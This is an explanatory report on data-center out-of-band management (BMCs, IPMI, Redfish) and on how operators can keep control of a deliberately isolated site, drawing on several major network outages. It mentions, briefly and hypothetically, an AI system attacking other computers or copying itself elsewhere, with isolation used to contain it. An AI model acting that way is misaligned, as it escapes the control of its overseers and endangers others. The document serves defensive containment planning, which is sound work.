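# Out-of-band management and operator access when a data center is deliberately isolated

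## What is out-of-band management, and what does it let an operator do?

Out-of-band management means monitoring, configuring, restarting and repairing computers through hardware and links that do not depend on the computers' own software or on the production network, which carries workloads and user traffic. Data centers need it because a large site has thousands of servers and few staff, and because some failures can be fixed only by cycling the power or changing the startup settings. Operators therefore install small controllers, text consoles and cables to create a separate management network for this work.

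Out-of-band management justifies its cost when the production network is unavailable. This usually happens by accident, but sometimes an operator cuts the network on purpose to isolate a site from the outside world while its servers keep running. Whether anyone can still control those servers depends on a chain of components, any of which may need the network that the operator has just cut.

### Restarting a frozen server

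An operator in another city would normally restart a server in-band, by logging in over the production network and typing a reboot command. This doesn't work if the server's operating system has frozen. The request reaches the server's network card, but the operating system can't accept the connection, check the password or start a command prompt, so the connection times out. The same thing happens if the server has no operating system yet or if someone has mistyped its network settings.

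To reset the server out of band, the operator logs in to a small separate computer on the same motherboard, which has its own network address, and orders a reset. The small computer triggers the reset circuit, the main processors start again from their firmware, and the operator watches the startup messages through the same connection. The frozen operating system is not involved. Intel, which publishes the main specification for such controllers, says their key characteristic is that inventory, monitoring, logging and recovery functions are "available independent of the main processors, BIOS, and operating system" (the BIOS is the firmware that starts the machine).

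Intel recommends using out-of-band management alongside in-band management, because management software running on a working operating system can offer finer control and better error handling than a controller on the motherboard. The controller is meant for times when operators cannot reach that software.

### The controller on the motherboard

The small computer is called the baseboard management controller, or BMC. Vendors sell it under their own names, such as iLO at HPE and iDRAC at Dell. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023), describes BMCs as trusted hardware components that operate separately from the operating system and firmware and allow remote control even when the system is shut down. The main server, with its processors and operating system, is called the host.

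A BMC has its own processor, working memory, flash storage, operating system (usually Linux) and store of user accounts, according to *Lights Out*, a 2026 talk on BMC security by the security researcher HD Moore. Reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing its disks changes nothing on the BMC.

The separation is useful because the BMC has power even when the host is off. A server's power supply has a main output, which feeds the host, and a small standby output, which is live whenever the server has mains power. In the server described in ManualsLib's *Platform Management*, a chapter from an older server manual, the standby output feeds the BMC, its memory and flash, and the network ports on the board that can carry management traffic. When someone plugs the server in, the BMC therefore boots and appears on the network. When someone then presses the power button, by hand or remotely,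 the host's firmware runs and the operating system loads. The BMC stays on when the host shuts down, and according to Moore, only removing mains power stops it.

When an operator switches off a server through its baseboard management controller (BMC), the BMC keeps running, so the server still contains a working computer with a network address.

A BMC also performs many tasks with nobody logged in. According to HPE's iLO 7 user guide (May 2025), the controller reads the server's temperatures, adjusts its fans, and powers the server off if its liquid cooling leaks. Under Intel's specification, a BMC keeps an event log in permanent storage for examination after a crash, and can follow preset rules to respond to a given event with a reset, a power-off or an alert. Only delivering the alert needs a network, so the other functions continue if the network cables are cut.

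Most of the documentation describes ordinary servers. For AI servers, the best direct evidence is NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, a post by the chip maker's security team. It confirms that the DGX H100, an NVIDIA system for AI work, relies on a BMC, and that administrators use BMCs to monitor hardware, change firmware settings and recover machines. The mechanism therefore carries over to AI sites. No vendor's manual can show how a particular AI company cables its BMCs or where it keeps the accounts for them.

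### What one login gives

Moore lists five capabilities that a single BMC login gives an operator. The simplest is turning the host on or off or resetting it. The second is using the host's screen, keyboard and mouse through a window, including in the startup menus that appear before an operating system loads. The third is access to the host's serial console, a text-only connection that shows startup and error messages and accepts typed commands.

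The fourth is boot media. The operator picks a disk image on a laptop, the BMC presents it to the host as a USB drive, and the host starts from it, which is how someone hundreds of kilometres away can install an operating system on an empty machine. Firmware is the fifth: the login allows the operator to replace the low-level software that starts the server. A person with all five can do nearly everything that a technician at the machine can do, short of touching the parts. (Attackers have noticed this as well.)

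Not every account can do all five. Intel's specification ranks accounts by privilege, and Moore read from vendors' firmware which level each command requires. Switching the host on or off needed the second-highest level, Operator, in 24 of the 25 product entries he tabulated. Firmware updates needed the highest, Administrator. The serial console needed only the lowest level in 19 of 22 entries. Moore cautions that these are the levels the firmware registers, and that finding out what a device enforces takes a separate measurement. Still, the difference between Operator and Administrator is useful for issuing a login that can shut down a server but not change its firmware.

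Not every server has a working BMC port. Some HPE models need an optional plug-in module for remote access. Without it, the BMC can be reached only from the host or, on models that have one, through a service port that requires someone to be at the machine. On some Dell generations, the BMC's dedicated network port needs a licence. Operators would benefit from checking for these limits before the data center is isolated.

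### Consoles, screens and power strips

BMCs are found in servers, while network switches and routers usually have a serial console port instead. An administrator can type commands through this port even when the device is forwarding no traffic. A console server connects to many of these ports and gives remote access to them over a network. The idea dates back to at least 1990, when Tom Fine presented a program called Console Server at a system administrators' conference. Its descendant, Conserver, can replay what a machine printed before it failed. A server with a BMC often does not need a separate serial cable, because the BMC can carry the console over the network, a function called Serial over LAN.

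Two other devices help when a machine has no BMC or its BMC has frozen. A remote keyboard-and-screen unit (an "IP KVM", for keyboard, video and mouse) plugs into a computer's ordinary sockets and sends the picture over the network, which suits machines without a BMC. A remotely switched power strip turns individual outlets on and off. Unlike a BMC, it also cuts the standby power, so switching the outlet off and on restarts a frozen BMC, though it crashes the host too.

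Moore's scan of the public internet gives a rough idea of how common each type of device is. Of the 126,151 devices that answered, 83,659 were BMCs, 6,345 were serial console servers, 875 were power strips and 707 were IP KVMs. Decoys set up by security researchers made up much of the rest. Careful operators don't expose their management devices to the internet, so the proportions inside a well-run data center may be quite different.

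### IPMI and Redfish

Operators with servers from several makers need a common set of commands, and two such sets exist. One is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which dates from 1998 and was backed by Intel, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell. The first version covered management inside the machine. Version 1.5, in 2001, added access over a local network or a modem. Version 2.0, in 2004, added encryption, Serial over LAN and support for virtual networks (VLANs), which separate different kinds of traffic on one cable. An IPMI command is a short coded message, and its core is the same whether it travels over a network, a serial line or a bus inside the chassis.

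DMTF (2015), an industry standards body, released version 1.0 of Redfish, the successor to IPMI, in August 2015, with Dell, HP, Intel, Lenovo, Microsoft and others leading the work. Redfish replaces IPMI's coded messages with ordinary web requests and readable text, so administrators can manage thousands of servers with scripting tools they already have. DMTF's *Introduction to Redfish* presents it as a secure replacement for IPMI over a network. IPMI is still far from fully replaced. HPE's 2025 controller accepts both, and 40,634 of the devices that answered Moore's scan still responded to IPMI.

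### One power-off command, step by step

An operator goes through other steps besides the BMC to reach a server. The chain below is generic; companies merge some steps, add others and use their own names.

Operator's laptop → login service → management link → management gateway → management switch → BMC → host power

1. The operator, at home or in an office, opens a management tool on a laptop and picks a server to switch off.
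2. The tool sends the operator to the company's login service, which checks a password and usually a second factor, and issues a credential that expires after some hours.
3. The request travels over the management link, the connection between the site's management network and operators elsewhere. This may be a leased private line, an encrypted tunnel over the internet or a mobile-phone modem.
4. At the site it arrives at the management gateway, the controlled entry point to the management network. The gateway checks the credential, records the session and passes the traffic on to the management network and nowhere else.
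5. A management switch forwards it to the right machine. Dell recommends cabling each BMC's port to a switch of this kind at the top of the rack.
6. The BMC checks a second login, its own. The command then arrives as an IPMI "Chassis Control" message or as a Redfish web request.
7. The BMC switches off the host's main power. A forced power-off needs no cooperation from the operating system. The BMC stays on and reports the new state back along the same path.

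Steps 2 and 6 deserve the closest look because a cabling diagram doesn't show them. HPE's controller accepts both local and directory accounts. A local account is stored on the BMC, which can check it without contacting another machine. A directory account is stored on a central server, which the BMC has to reach during the login. If the site uses the Kerberos login system, the two machines' clocks must also agree. Directory accounts are much easier to administer, since a departing employee's access to ten thousand servers can be removed in one step. But with these accounts, a working BMC on a working cable can reject a legitimate operator because another machine is unreachable.

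That other machine is a shared dependency, meaning that both the production network and the management path need it, so losing it disables both. Operators keep emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, for when the normal login service is down.

### Reserved port or shared port

The management path is separate only if the BMC has its own network port, cabled to a management switch. A BMC can instead share a port with the host.

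On H3C's servers, the BMC shares the host's network port through an internal sideband link to the host's network card, called NC-SI (H3C, 2024). The card checks each arriving packet and passes the BMC those with the BMC's hardware address or VLAN number. The card runs on standby power, so this works even when the host is switched off. But the BMC and the host share one cable, one switch port and, as Moore points out, one set of access rules, which were written for the server.

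Unplugging the production cable disconnects the host from the production network. If the BMC has a reserved port, it stays connected, and the operator can still open the console, check the host's state and switch it off. If the BMC shares the host's port, it loses its connection too, and nobody outside the machine can reach either one, even though both may be running normally.

The shared port also has smaller faults. HPE warns that the BMC becomes unreachable for two to eight seconds at server startup and whenever the operating system loads or unloads its network driver, which may disconnect an open console or a mounted disk image. An operator is likely to be watching at those moments. HPE's shared connection is also limited to 100 megabits per second, so a 5-gigabyte installation image takes nearly seven minutes at best, compared with 40 seconds over Dell's 1-gigabit reserved port.

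HPE prefers the reserved port, and Dell's *Help Me Choose* page gives it as both the default and the security recommendation. People still choose a shared port because it needs less cabling, a benefit Dell mentions. Citrix's *Specify the port for IPMI BMC failover*, written for a line of network appliances, says that a reserved port removes a single point of failure, while a shared one reduces cabling costs. For 5,000 servers, reserved ports require 5,000 more cables and, at 48 ports to a switch, 105 more switches.

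Many BMCs offer a compromise called failover, in which the BMC moves to another port if its own stops working. Lenovo's *Network Settings* page lists four options: no failover, or failover to an onboard port or either of two kinds of add-in card. On the Citrix appliances, failover is the default. It mostly helps an operator worried about a broken cable, but it does not always work. Dell's support note *iDRAC failed path does not fail over to remaining available LOM ports* describes a server model whose BMC stayed on its dead port until somebody at the server unplugged and replugged the cable of the port that was to take over.

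For an operator who wants to isolate a site, failover that works is a greater worry than failover that fails, because it can move a BMC onto the production network without anyone choosing it. *IPMI interface doesn't work for new MTP installations* (MarlosBarroso, 2015) describes a Supermicro server whose BMC moves to the first ordinary network port if its own port has no cable when the server receives power. If a technician forgets or pulls one management cable and the rack then briefly loses power, the BMC comes back on the production network, while the site's drawings still show two separate networks. An administrator can also switch the port mode with a single command. Inspecting the cables is therefore not enough to confirm that the networks are separate, and somebody has to read the setting on each BMC.

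The host and its BMC are also connected directly inside the server, through a host interface, so unplugging cables does not separate them. On HPE's current model, for example, the host's operating system has a virtual network card that connects straight to the BMC. This is convenient for administrators but a concern when they do not trust the host.

### Three degrees of isolation

An operator might cut a site off for several reasons. Intruders may be inside the network, and isolation stops them from giving commands or taking data out. A faulty update or an overload may be spreading from site to site. A government may order the isolation. Or an AI system running on the servers may be acting outside its authority, for instance by attacking other computers or copying itself elsewhere, and the operator wants to contain it while people investigate. Switching everything off would also stop the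 AI system, but would erase whatever the machines hold in memory and halt unrelated work on the site.

These cases require cutting different links. In partial isolation, the site loses its internet links but keeps its private links to the operator's other sites. In isolation with a management link, every production link is cut and only the management link leaves the site. In full isolation, no network link leaves the site. The table applies these definitions to the chain. Its entries are deduced from how the parts connect, and no one has published a test of them on an AI site.

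| Part of the chain | Partial isolation | Isolation with a management link | Full isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's laptop, outside the site | Works, by way of another of the operator's sites | Works | Cut off |
| Login service | Works if it runs on the operator's own sites | Works if it is on site or at the far end of the management link | Works only if there is a copy on site |
| Management link | Works on a private line; fails if it runs over the internet | Works | Cut |
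| Management gateway and switch | Work | Work | Work, for staff in the building |
| BMC on a reserved port | Works | Works | Works, for staff in the building |
| BMC on a shared port | Works | Reachable only if the site joins its production switches to the management network | Reachable for staff who connect to the production switches |

The BMC on a reserved port works in all three columns because cutting a building's outside links doesn't affect the standby power, the controller or the few metres of cable between the rack and its switch. The failures occur further up the chain, and many depend on decisions made years earlier for cost or convenience. For example, an encrypted tunnel over the internet is normally a cheap and sensible management link, but it stops working if the operator cuts the internet connection.

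Shared ports do worst in the middle column, where the operator cuts production links at the edge of the site. The cable between server and production switch stays plugged in, so the BMC is still connected to the production network, but that network no longer has a link out of the site. To reach the BMC from outside, the operator has to connect the production switches to the management network, which connects the network that was meant to be isolated to the one link that still leaves the site. VLANs can separate the two kinds of traffic on the same switches, but the isolation then depends on switch configuration rather than on the absence of a cable.

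Full isolation cuts off remote operators, but on-site access still works. A technician can plug a laptop into the management switch or, on the HPE model, connect it by USB to a server's service port to reach that server's web page and console. The technician still needs an account that the BMC can check without relying on outside systems.

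## Why have operators lost access when production networks failed?

Accidental failures of production networks are the closest available test of deliberate isolation, because both leave operators in much the same position, with staff elsewhere managing the equipment through whatever still works. Five large operators lost control of their equipment in such failures between 2018 and 2024: the telecoms companies CenturyLink and Rogers, and Google, Facebook and OpenAI.

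A planned cut should be easier to manage than these accidental outages in some respects. Staff in the outages first had to find out what had happened, whereas an operator who cuts a site off knows the cause and can prepare logins, phones and people. Several of the outages also hit a whole company at once, while isolating a single site would leave the operator's other sites running. A planned cut is harder in other respects. Nothing inside the failed networks was hostile, so staff could believe the logs and expect equipment to carry out any command that reached it. They could also end the emergency by reconnecting, whereas an operator who is containing an intruder or an AI system has to keep working with the links down, perhaps for days.

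These cases can show how operators lose access, but not how often, because an outage that staff fix over a working out-of-band link seldom leads to a public report about that link.

### The backbone failure at Facebook

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went offline for about six hours. Facebook explained in an engineering post the next day that the fault began in its backbone, the private network that links its data centers. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to check the backbone's available capacity, but it shut down every connection in the backbone. Facebook had a tool to block dangerous commands, but a bug let this one through.

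The loss of the backbone then cut off Facebook's DNS, the system that translates a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a server. Facebook's DNS servers were in smaller facilities that connect the backbone to the internet, and they announced their own addresses through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange routes. Facebook had set them to withdraw those announcements whenever they could not reach its data centers, because that normally indicates a bad connection. With the whole backbone down, the servers at every facility failed this check and withdrew their announcements, so the rest of the internet had no route to them even though they were still running.

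Engineers could not reach the data centers over the usual network, nor could they use many of their internal tools to investigate, because those tools needed DNS. Companies build out-of-band networks for this situation. But Facebook said "our primary and out-of-band network access was down", and it had to send engineers to the buildings.

Facebook gave no reason for the out-of-band failure in that post or in its shorter first statement. A year later, Francois Richard, who works with the company's reliability team, gave a conference talk on the outage. The abstract of the talk, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022), mentions the damage to internal tools but not the out-of-band path.

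On the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group, Hank Nussbacher asked why Facebook's staff couldn't get in out of band. Hauke Lampe offered a "speculative guess" that Facebook might have had out-of-band access only to a few outward-facing routers in each data center, since a dedicated line to every rack's switch would cost too much. If the error had withdrawn the internal routes all the way down to the racks, he suggested, reaching those few routers would not have helped much. Nussbacher (2021), in the thread *Facebook post-mortems*, disagreed because an out-of-band path by definition doesn't depend on the production network's routes. He said it usually consists of a local broadband line or wireless modem plugged into the router.

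Nussbacher was describing how such a path ought to work, and Lampe how far it might reach, so they may both be right. However, Facebook wrote that the access itself was down, which counts somewhat against Lampe because it suggests that engineers never got as far as the outward-facing routers. The path could have failed at several points between laptop and BMC. The management link may have run over the backbone, the engineers' tools may have looked up the management gateway by name, or the gateway may have relied on a login service in an unreachable data center. The published facts fit any of these. An operator planning an isolation would have to rule out each one separately, because a private modem line can replace a lost backbone but cannot resolve the gateway's name or check a password.

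APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes*, a commentary on the company's first statement, could not determine from outside the company whether the tools had failed because of DNS or the missing routes. Facebook's fuller post attributes the failure to DNS. Since the routes were also gone, restoring DNS alone would probably not have given the engineers their access back.

### The core network at Rogers

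Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, had a similar failure on 8 July 2022. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review of the outage for Canada's telecoms regulator, found that the company's management network relied on the same core network that carried its customers' traffic.

The outage began during the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the whole process as high risk, but its risk-scoring algorithm had lowered the rating to "low" by the sixth phase because earlier phases had gone well. Staff could therefore make the change without laboratory testing or senior approval. At 4:43 a.m. they deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core. The filter had kept the full list of internet routes out of the core routers' internal routing system. Without it,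 the core routers received more routes than they could handle. They had no limit on how many they would accept, so they ran out of memory and processor time and began failing within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service.

Rogers lost its management network at the same moment as its production network, and employees working remotely could not get into it. The network operations centre, from which staff monitor and repair equipment, had no backup line from another provider, and neither did other critical sites. Staff could not reach the systems that hold subscribers' details. Most damagingly, they could not at first read the error logs on the crashed routers.

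Without the logs, technicians concentrated on the core routers, which had visibly failed, although the fault was in the distribution routers feeding them. Rogers had also made several changes in the same overnight maintenance window, and the incident team suspected two of them. The team needed about 14 hours to identify the cause. Rogers restored service to some subscribers less than two hours later and to the rest gradually until 7:00 the next morning, 26 hours after the deletion.

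The staff could not easily reach each other either, because most of them used Rogers phones and Rogers internet connections. The company's plan for calling together its crisis team depended on working phones. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers was sending rival companies' SIM cards to its remote sites by hand so that people there could talk to the emergency operations centre. Managers seem to have been unsure for some time whether a mistake had caused the outage. At 6:00 the chief technology officer contacted his counterparts at Bell and TELUS, Rogers' main rivals, and warned them of possible cyberattacks.

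Much of this would not recur in a planned isolation. The operator would know why the network was down, and an AI company's staff don't normally get their mobile service from the data center they are cutting off. They may well use a chat or paging system that runs there, which is worth checking beforehand. The missing logs are more worrying, because an operator who isolates a site to contain an intruder or a misbehaving AI system needs to see what the machines are doing, if only to judge whether the containment is working. A BMC's serial console can show a single server's messages, but the central system that collects logs from thousands of servers normally runs over the production network.

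In assessing the outage, Xona faulted the management arrangements around Rogers' core network rather than the core's design, which it considered typical of a large provider. It concluded from the missing backup lines that Rogers had not thoroughly practised its disaster plan. Rogers has since built a physically separate management network.

### The management channel at CenturyLink

A separate management channel does not by itself guarantee access. At CenturyLink, an American telecoms company, such a channel helped spread the fault that locked engineers out.

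CenturyLink carried long-distance traffic over optical fibre, through nodes built by Infinera. On 27 December 2018, a switching module in Denver generated four malformed packets of management data. Neither company could find out why. The FCC (2019), the US telecoms regulator, published a report on the outage the following August, and a blog post, *Summary of CenturyLink's December 27, 2018 outage* (2019), reproduces its central passage. The packets had valid headers and checksums, so the nodes accepted them. They had a broadcast address, so each node sent them on to all its neighbours, including the one they had come from. They had no expiry time, so no node discarded them as too old.

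The packets travelled along the manufacturer's proprietary management channel. According to the trade publication Telecompetitor, this channel was meant to reroute traffic quickly after a failure, and the manufacturer had left it on by default. The copies multiplied until the nodes were using their processing power to handle them. The modules inside each node then fell out of sync, and the nodes stopped carrying customers' traffic.

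The flood also locked out administrators, because a node with a saturated processor can't respond to a login. In a letter to customers headed *Final Transport IP and Local Ethernet Network Event*, CenturyLink (2018) acknowledged that it had lost visibility into its management network and that this had prolonged the outage. Engineers first suspected a device in San Antonio and isolated it, which helped only a little. By mid-morning they could not troubleshoot many of the affected sites remotely, so the company sent technicians to Kansas City, New Orleans, Atlanta and Chicago. The module in Denver had raised no alarm, and staff identified it only by capturing packets and tracing them to their source.

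The Register's *How four rotten packets broke CenturyLink's network for 37 hours* (2019) reports the regulator's timeline of the outage. The first connections stalled at 03:56 Eastern time, and engineers removed the faulty module at 21:02, some 17 hours later. The outage continued because the packets kept circulating among the other nodes. Engineers didn't regain full visibility of the network until 11:30 the next day.

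CenturyLink recovered by closing the management channel, although Facebook and Rogers had suffered from the lack of a management path. Soon after midnight, according to the regulator's account reposted in Slashdot's *How Malformed Packets Caused CenturyLink's 37-Hour, Nationwide Outage*, engineers began instructing the nodes to ignore the malformed packets and switched the channel off. CenturyLink later disabled these channels across its network.

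Two kinds of traffic can travel on separate channels and still depend on one processor. This seems to apply to BMCs and consoles too, although they are different equipment from optical nodes. A BMC's processor is small, so a flood of packets on a management network might leave thousands of BMCs unable to respond, though nobody reported this in any of these outages.

### Overload at Google and OpenAI

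Google's engineers still had a network during the outage of 2 June 2019, but they shared it with everyone else. Google Cloud (2019) traced the outage to software that automates maintenance. A maintenance event in one location should have stopped a limited set of programs there. Because of two configuration mistakes and a bug, the software also stopped the programs that control Google's network in several other locations. A few minutes later, routes between those locations dropped out. Google Cloud said in its first statement that some regions lost the use of more than half their network capacity. The links that were left could not carry all the remaining traffic.

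Google's engineers received an alert within two minutes but needed 76 minutes to find the cause. Their debugging tools were competing with customers' traffic for the same congested links. Google's backup plans for this, which included lowering the priority of less important traffic and sending engineers to secure facilities built to survive catastrophic failures, took time to carry out.

Fixing the fault took longer than finding it. Once every copy of the network control software in a location had stopped, its configuration data was lost, and engineers had to rebuild and redistribute it. They began sending out the new configuration at 14:03, more than two hours after the outage began, and restored full service at 16:10. Google promised to make the software keep its configuration.

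Congestion of this kind is a minor concern for an isolated site, because outside traffic stops as soon as the operator cuts the production links. It would matter if the remaining management link had little bandwidth and staff tried to send large files over it. The lost configuration is more widely relevant, because a switch or server that fetches its settings from another site at startup may run normally during an isolation but fail when an operator restarts it.

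OpenAI, the only one of the five companies whose main business is AI, had an outage on 11 December 2024. *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), its post-mortem, describes a failure of Kubernetes, the software that decides which programs run on which servers in a cluster, and reports no broken or congested network link. Kubernetes has a control plane, which administers the cluster, and a data plane, where the programs run. That afternoon, OpenAI installed a new monitoring service on all of its hundreds of clusters, and the service made every server send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane. Each request took more computation in a larger cluster, and in the largest clusters, thousands of servers together overwhelmed the control plane. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before without trouble, but the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain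 size.

Alerts went off at 15:13, and by 15:16 the engineers knew the cause. To fix the problem, they needed to remove the monitoring service, but the control plane was too busy to accept the command. They tried three things at once: shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the control plane's administrative interface so that no new requests could arrive, and giving the control plane more capacity. The first cluster recovered at 16:36 and the last at 19:38, more than four hours after the engineers had identified the cause.

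OpenAI's outage is closer to a planned isolation than Rogers' 14-hour search is, because the operator of a deliberately isolated site also knows the cause from the start. Switching off enough servers through their BMCs would presumably have relieved OpenAI's control plane, though OpenAI does not say how it shrank its clusters or whether it used BMCs. However, a BMC can't remove one program from a cluster's list of things to run, so a server that restarted through its BMC and rejoined the cluster would have received the monitoring service again. An operator who wants to stop a single AI workload and leave the site's other work running therefore needs access to the cluster's control plane as well as the BMCs, and the out-of-band network may not reach the control plane.

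OpenAI acknowledged that it could not guarantee access to the control plane when the servers were overloading it, and said it would build an emergency route.

### Failures that arrive late

Some of these dependencies failed only after a delay. Google had designed its network to "fail static", which means to keep forwarding traffic on its last instructions if the control software disappeared. It did so for several minutes before the routes dropped out. At OpenAI, programs find each other through a DNS service that needs the Kubernetes control plane. Each server cached recent answers, so programs could still find each other at out-of-date but usable addresses until the caches expired over the following 20 minutes. By then OpenAI had installed the faulty service everywhere, and the servers' new DNS requests added to the load on the control plane. Facebook's names disappeared much faster because,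 as APNIC Labs points out, the company had told other networks to keep its DNS answers only briefly.

An operator who tests an isolation by pulling the links for five minutes could therefore find no problem, yet lose access twenty minutes into a longer isolation. Login credentials may also cause a delayed loss of access. An operator who was already logged in when the links were cut might work normally until the credential expired hours later, and then be unable to renew it. The credential example is a deduction from how such services work, and none of the five companies reported it.

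Automatic safety rules can also respond to an isolation in ways that the operator did not choose. A rule written for smaller faults made Facebook's DNS servers withdraw from the internet. At Google, some of the gateways for customers' encrypted connections stayed down until engineers stepped in, because of a setting meant to protect the gateways from incorrect changes.

### Sending people to the building

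At Facebook, Rogers and CenturyLink, people on site had to do work that nobody could do remotely. Getting them there took time, and distance accounted for only part of the delay.

Facebook's data centers are hard to enter by design. Even with physical access, engineers found the hardware and routers difficult to modify, because the company had hardened them against intruders who might get that far. Staff had to activate special access procedures before they could start work. Reports on Twitter claimed that the company's office doors had locked employees out, but APNIC Labs put these among the "more fanciful" accounts, and Facebook's post does not mention locked offices. The company judged that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. An AI company with valuable models to protect would probably make the same choice and face the same delay.

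Rogers' staff reached the network operations centre two hours and seven minutes after the outage began. Xona could not establish when they reached the other sites, but it considered the response slow for such a serious outage and thought that staff should be based near every critical site. CenturyLink had decided by about 09:45 Eastern time to send technicians, and it regained remote control of Chicago and Atlanta at 16:35. It later found other nodes that technicians could repair only by logging in on site.

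These delays should shrink in a planned isolation, since the operator can have staff inside the building before cutting the links. How much they can do there depends partly on rehearsal. Facebook had for years run drills in which it took a service, a data center or an entire region offline. The drills helped at the end of the outage, when power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. But Facebook had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone, so it had not tested whether its engineers could get in without it.

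### Which dependencies failed

For each outage, the table covers five components an operator needs to reach equipment. "No mention" means the published accounts do not discuss the component, which may have worked or may not have been tried.

The login column is the emptiest because none of the five companies blamed its central login service, although it is an obvious shared dependency. This is possibly because most of the engineers lost the path before they reached a login prompt, so the outages did not really test the login service. Three other dependencies have no column because each caused trouble in only one case: staff phones at Rogers, node processors at CenturyLink and stored configuration at Google.

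| Outage | Link to the equipment | Name service | Login | Tools | Building entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenturyLink, December 2018 | Nodes too overloaded to answer | No mention | Some nodes needed a login in person | Lost sight of the management network | Technicians sent to at least four cities |
| Google, June 2019 | Congested but not cut | No mention | No mention for staff | Slowed by congestion | Engineers travelled to secure facilities, which added to the delay |
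| Facebook, October 2021 | Backbone and out-of-band access both down; no reason given for the second | Failed | No mention | Many failed with the name service | Slow because of security procedures |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Management network failed with the core; no backup line | No mention | No mention | No router logs at first | Over two hours to the operations centre |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | No mention of a failure | Failed as stored answers expired | No mention | Cluster control plane too overloaded to accept the fix | No mention |

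## How can operator access be built to survive a deliberate cut?

An operator who wants to keep control of an isolated site has to remove every dependency on the production network from the command chain between laptop and BMC. Most of the advice on this comes from telecoms. After the 2022 Rogers outage, Canada's regulator collected recommendations for making networks more resilient. In December 2024, after hackers affiliated with China had broken into large phone companies, CISA and other security agencies from four countries published *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*. They had not revised it as of August 2025.

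The advice carries over fairly well to AI sites, which use similar switches, consoles and login servers. But telecoms companies prepare for accidents and outside intruders, and after an accident they want to reconnect as soon as they can. An operator who isolates a site on purpose may want to keep it isolated for days, so some of the advice needs adapting.

### A second way out of the building

The most direct way to keep a management link is to lease a fibre line from a carrier that does not supply the site's production links. The management link then depends on neither the company's own backbone nor its usual carrier. After studying the Rogers outage, Xona Partners recommended that all telecoms companies should do this for their operations centres and other critical remote sites.

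Two carriers may run their cables through the same duct, so using both does not guarantee separate routes. In its *Network and service resilience guidance for communication providers*, the UK regulator Ofcom therefore expects core sites to have physically separate paths that can survive the loss of a duct or a cable bundle. A Canadian industry committee goes further and recommends separate entry points into the building where practicable. Separation also matters in a deliberate cut, because a technician told to disconnect everything in one cable tray will disconnect the management line too if it runs through that tray. A separate route requires a monthly rental and possibly some digging, which could be expensive at a remote site with only one fibre route.

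A cellular modem or satellite terminal avoids the site's ground cables. Xona suggested satellite links for the most strategic locations, and noted that low- and medium-orbit satellites could provide extra redundancy for out-of-band management. Both options are quick to install, but their connections can be slow. A text console needs very little capacity, but a 5-gigabyte installation image would take over an hour to transfer on a 10-megabit-per-second link. The nearest cell tower may also send its traffic over the same regional fibre as the data center, in which case cutting that fibre could disconnect the modem too.

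Satellite management links do not seem to be established practice, even among telecoms companies. In a May letter, *Telecom* (2026), staff at the CRTC, the Canadian regulator, asked carriers how they planned to use satellites and what was holding them back. The letter listed out-of-band management as one of the uses.

The cheapest backup links also conflict with security advice. Cellular, satellite and broadband services normally connect to the internet, and the operator runs an encrypted tunnel across it. CISA and its partners tell operators not to manage devices from the internet and to accept management only from trusted devices on trusted networks. A well-configured tunnel might satisfy this advice, but a private line satisfies it more clearly and costs more. If the operator later moves to full isolation, somebody has to find and unplug every modem, so the site needs an accurate list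 of them.

### Separate switches or virtual ones

Inside the building, the operator can give the management network its own cables and switches, or run it as a virtual network (VLAN) on the production ones. The VLAN is much cheaper, and the two designs work alike until somebody disconnects or attacks the production equipment. The entries below follow from how the parts connect.

| Event | Physically separate network | Virtual network on the production switches |
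|---|---|---|
| The operator unplugs the production fibres at the edge of the site | Works | Works inside the building; staff elsewhere can reach it only if a management link plugs into the production switches |
| The operator unplugs the servers' production cables | Works | Fails for every BMC that uses those cables |
| The operator switches off the production switches | Works | Fails, even for staff in the building |
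| The production switches crash | Works | Fails |
| An intruder takes control of a production switch | The intruder gets no direct connection to the management network | The intruder can shut the management network down or join it |

A virtual network can survive a cut at the edge of the site, but not one at the switches or racks. This is a serious limitation, because an operator who distrusts the servers may well want to cut close to them.

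CISA and its partners recommend that operators build a physically separate management network and configure network equipment to accept management commands only from it. They treat VLANs as an additional layer of separation. They also recommend blocking management connections between managed devices, so that an intruder who takes over one device can't use it to manage another.

Xona asked for both physical and logical separation. The management network needs its own routing and its own block of addresses as well as its own hardware. If the management routers learn their routes from the production routers, a fault like the one at Rogers could spread from one to the other even when their cables are separate.

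The hardware is probably the largest cost in the chain. The 5,000 servers in the earlier example needed 5,000 extra cables and 105 extra switches for their BMCs alone. At an AI site, the machines that run the cluster's control plane should also have a separate management connection. If the control plane were overloaded, as OpenAI's was, an operator could still log in to those machines and block the traffic that was overloading them.

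### Addresses, names and clocks

Machines joined by a working cable still need network addresses to reach each other. Many networks use a service called DHCP to lease each device an address for a limited time. If the DHCP server is at another site, a BMC may keep its address for hours after the cut and then lose it when the lease expires. The operator can prevent this by giving every BMC a permanent address or by running a DHCP server on the management network. Permanent addresses don't require a server, but someone has to assign thousands of them and keep the list correct.

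Name lookup must also work during a cut, as Facebook's outage showed. A small DNS server on the management network, holding only the names of management equipment, removes the dependency on the company's main DNS service. Operators can also keep a list of IP addresses on their laptops as a backup. The main burden is updating both as people replace equipment. If a site neglects this, operators may discover the wrong entries only when they need them during a cut.

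Encrypted logins also depend on certificates, which are easier to overlook. CISA and its partners tell operators to use certificates from a proper certificate authority instead of self-signed ones, and to renew them before they expire. A laptop that connects to a BMC by IP address may reject a certificate that was issued for a name. A device whose clock has drifted may reject a valid certificate as expired, and some software also tries to contact the issuer to check that a certificate is still valid. An isolated site therefore needs both its own time source and certificates that will last longer than any isolation the operator has planned for.

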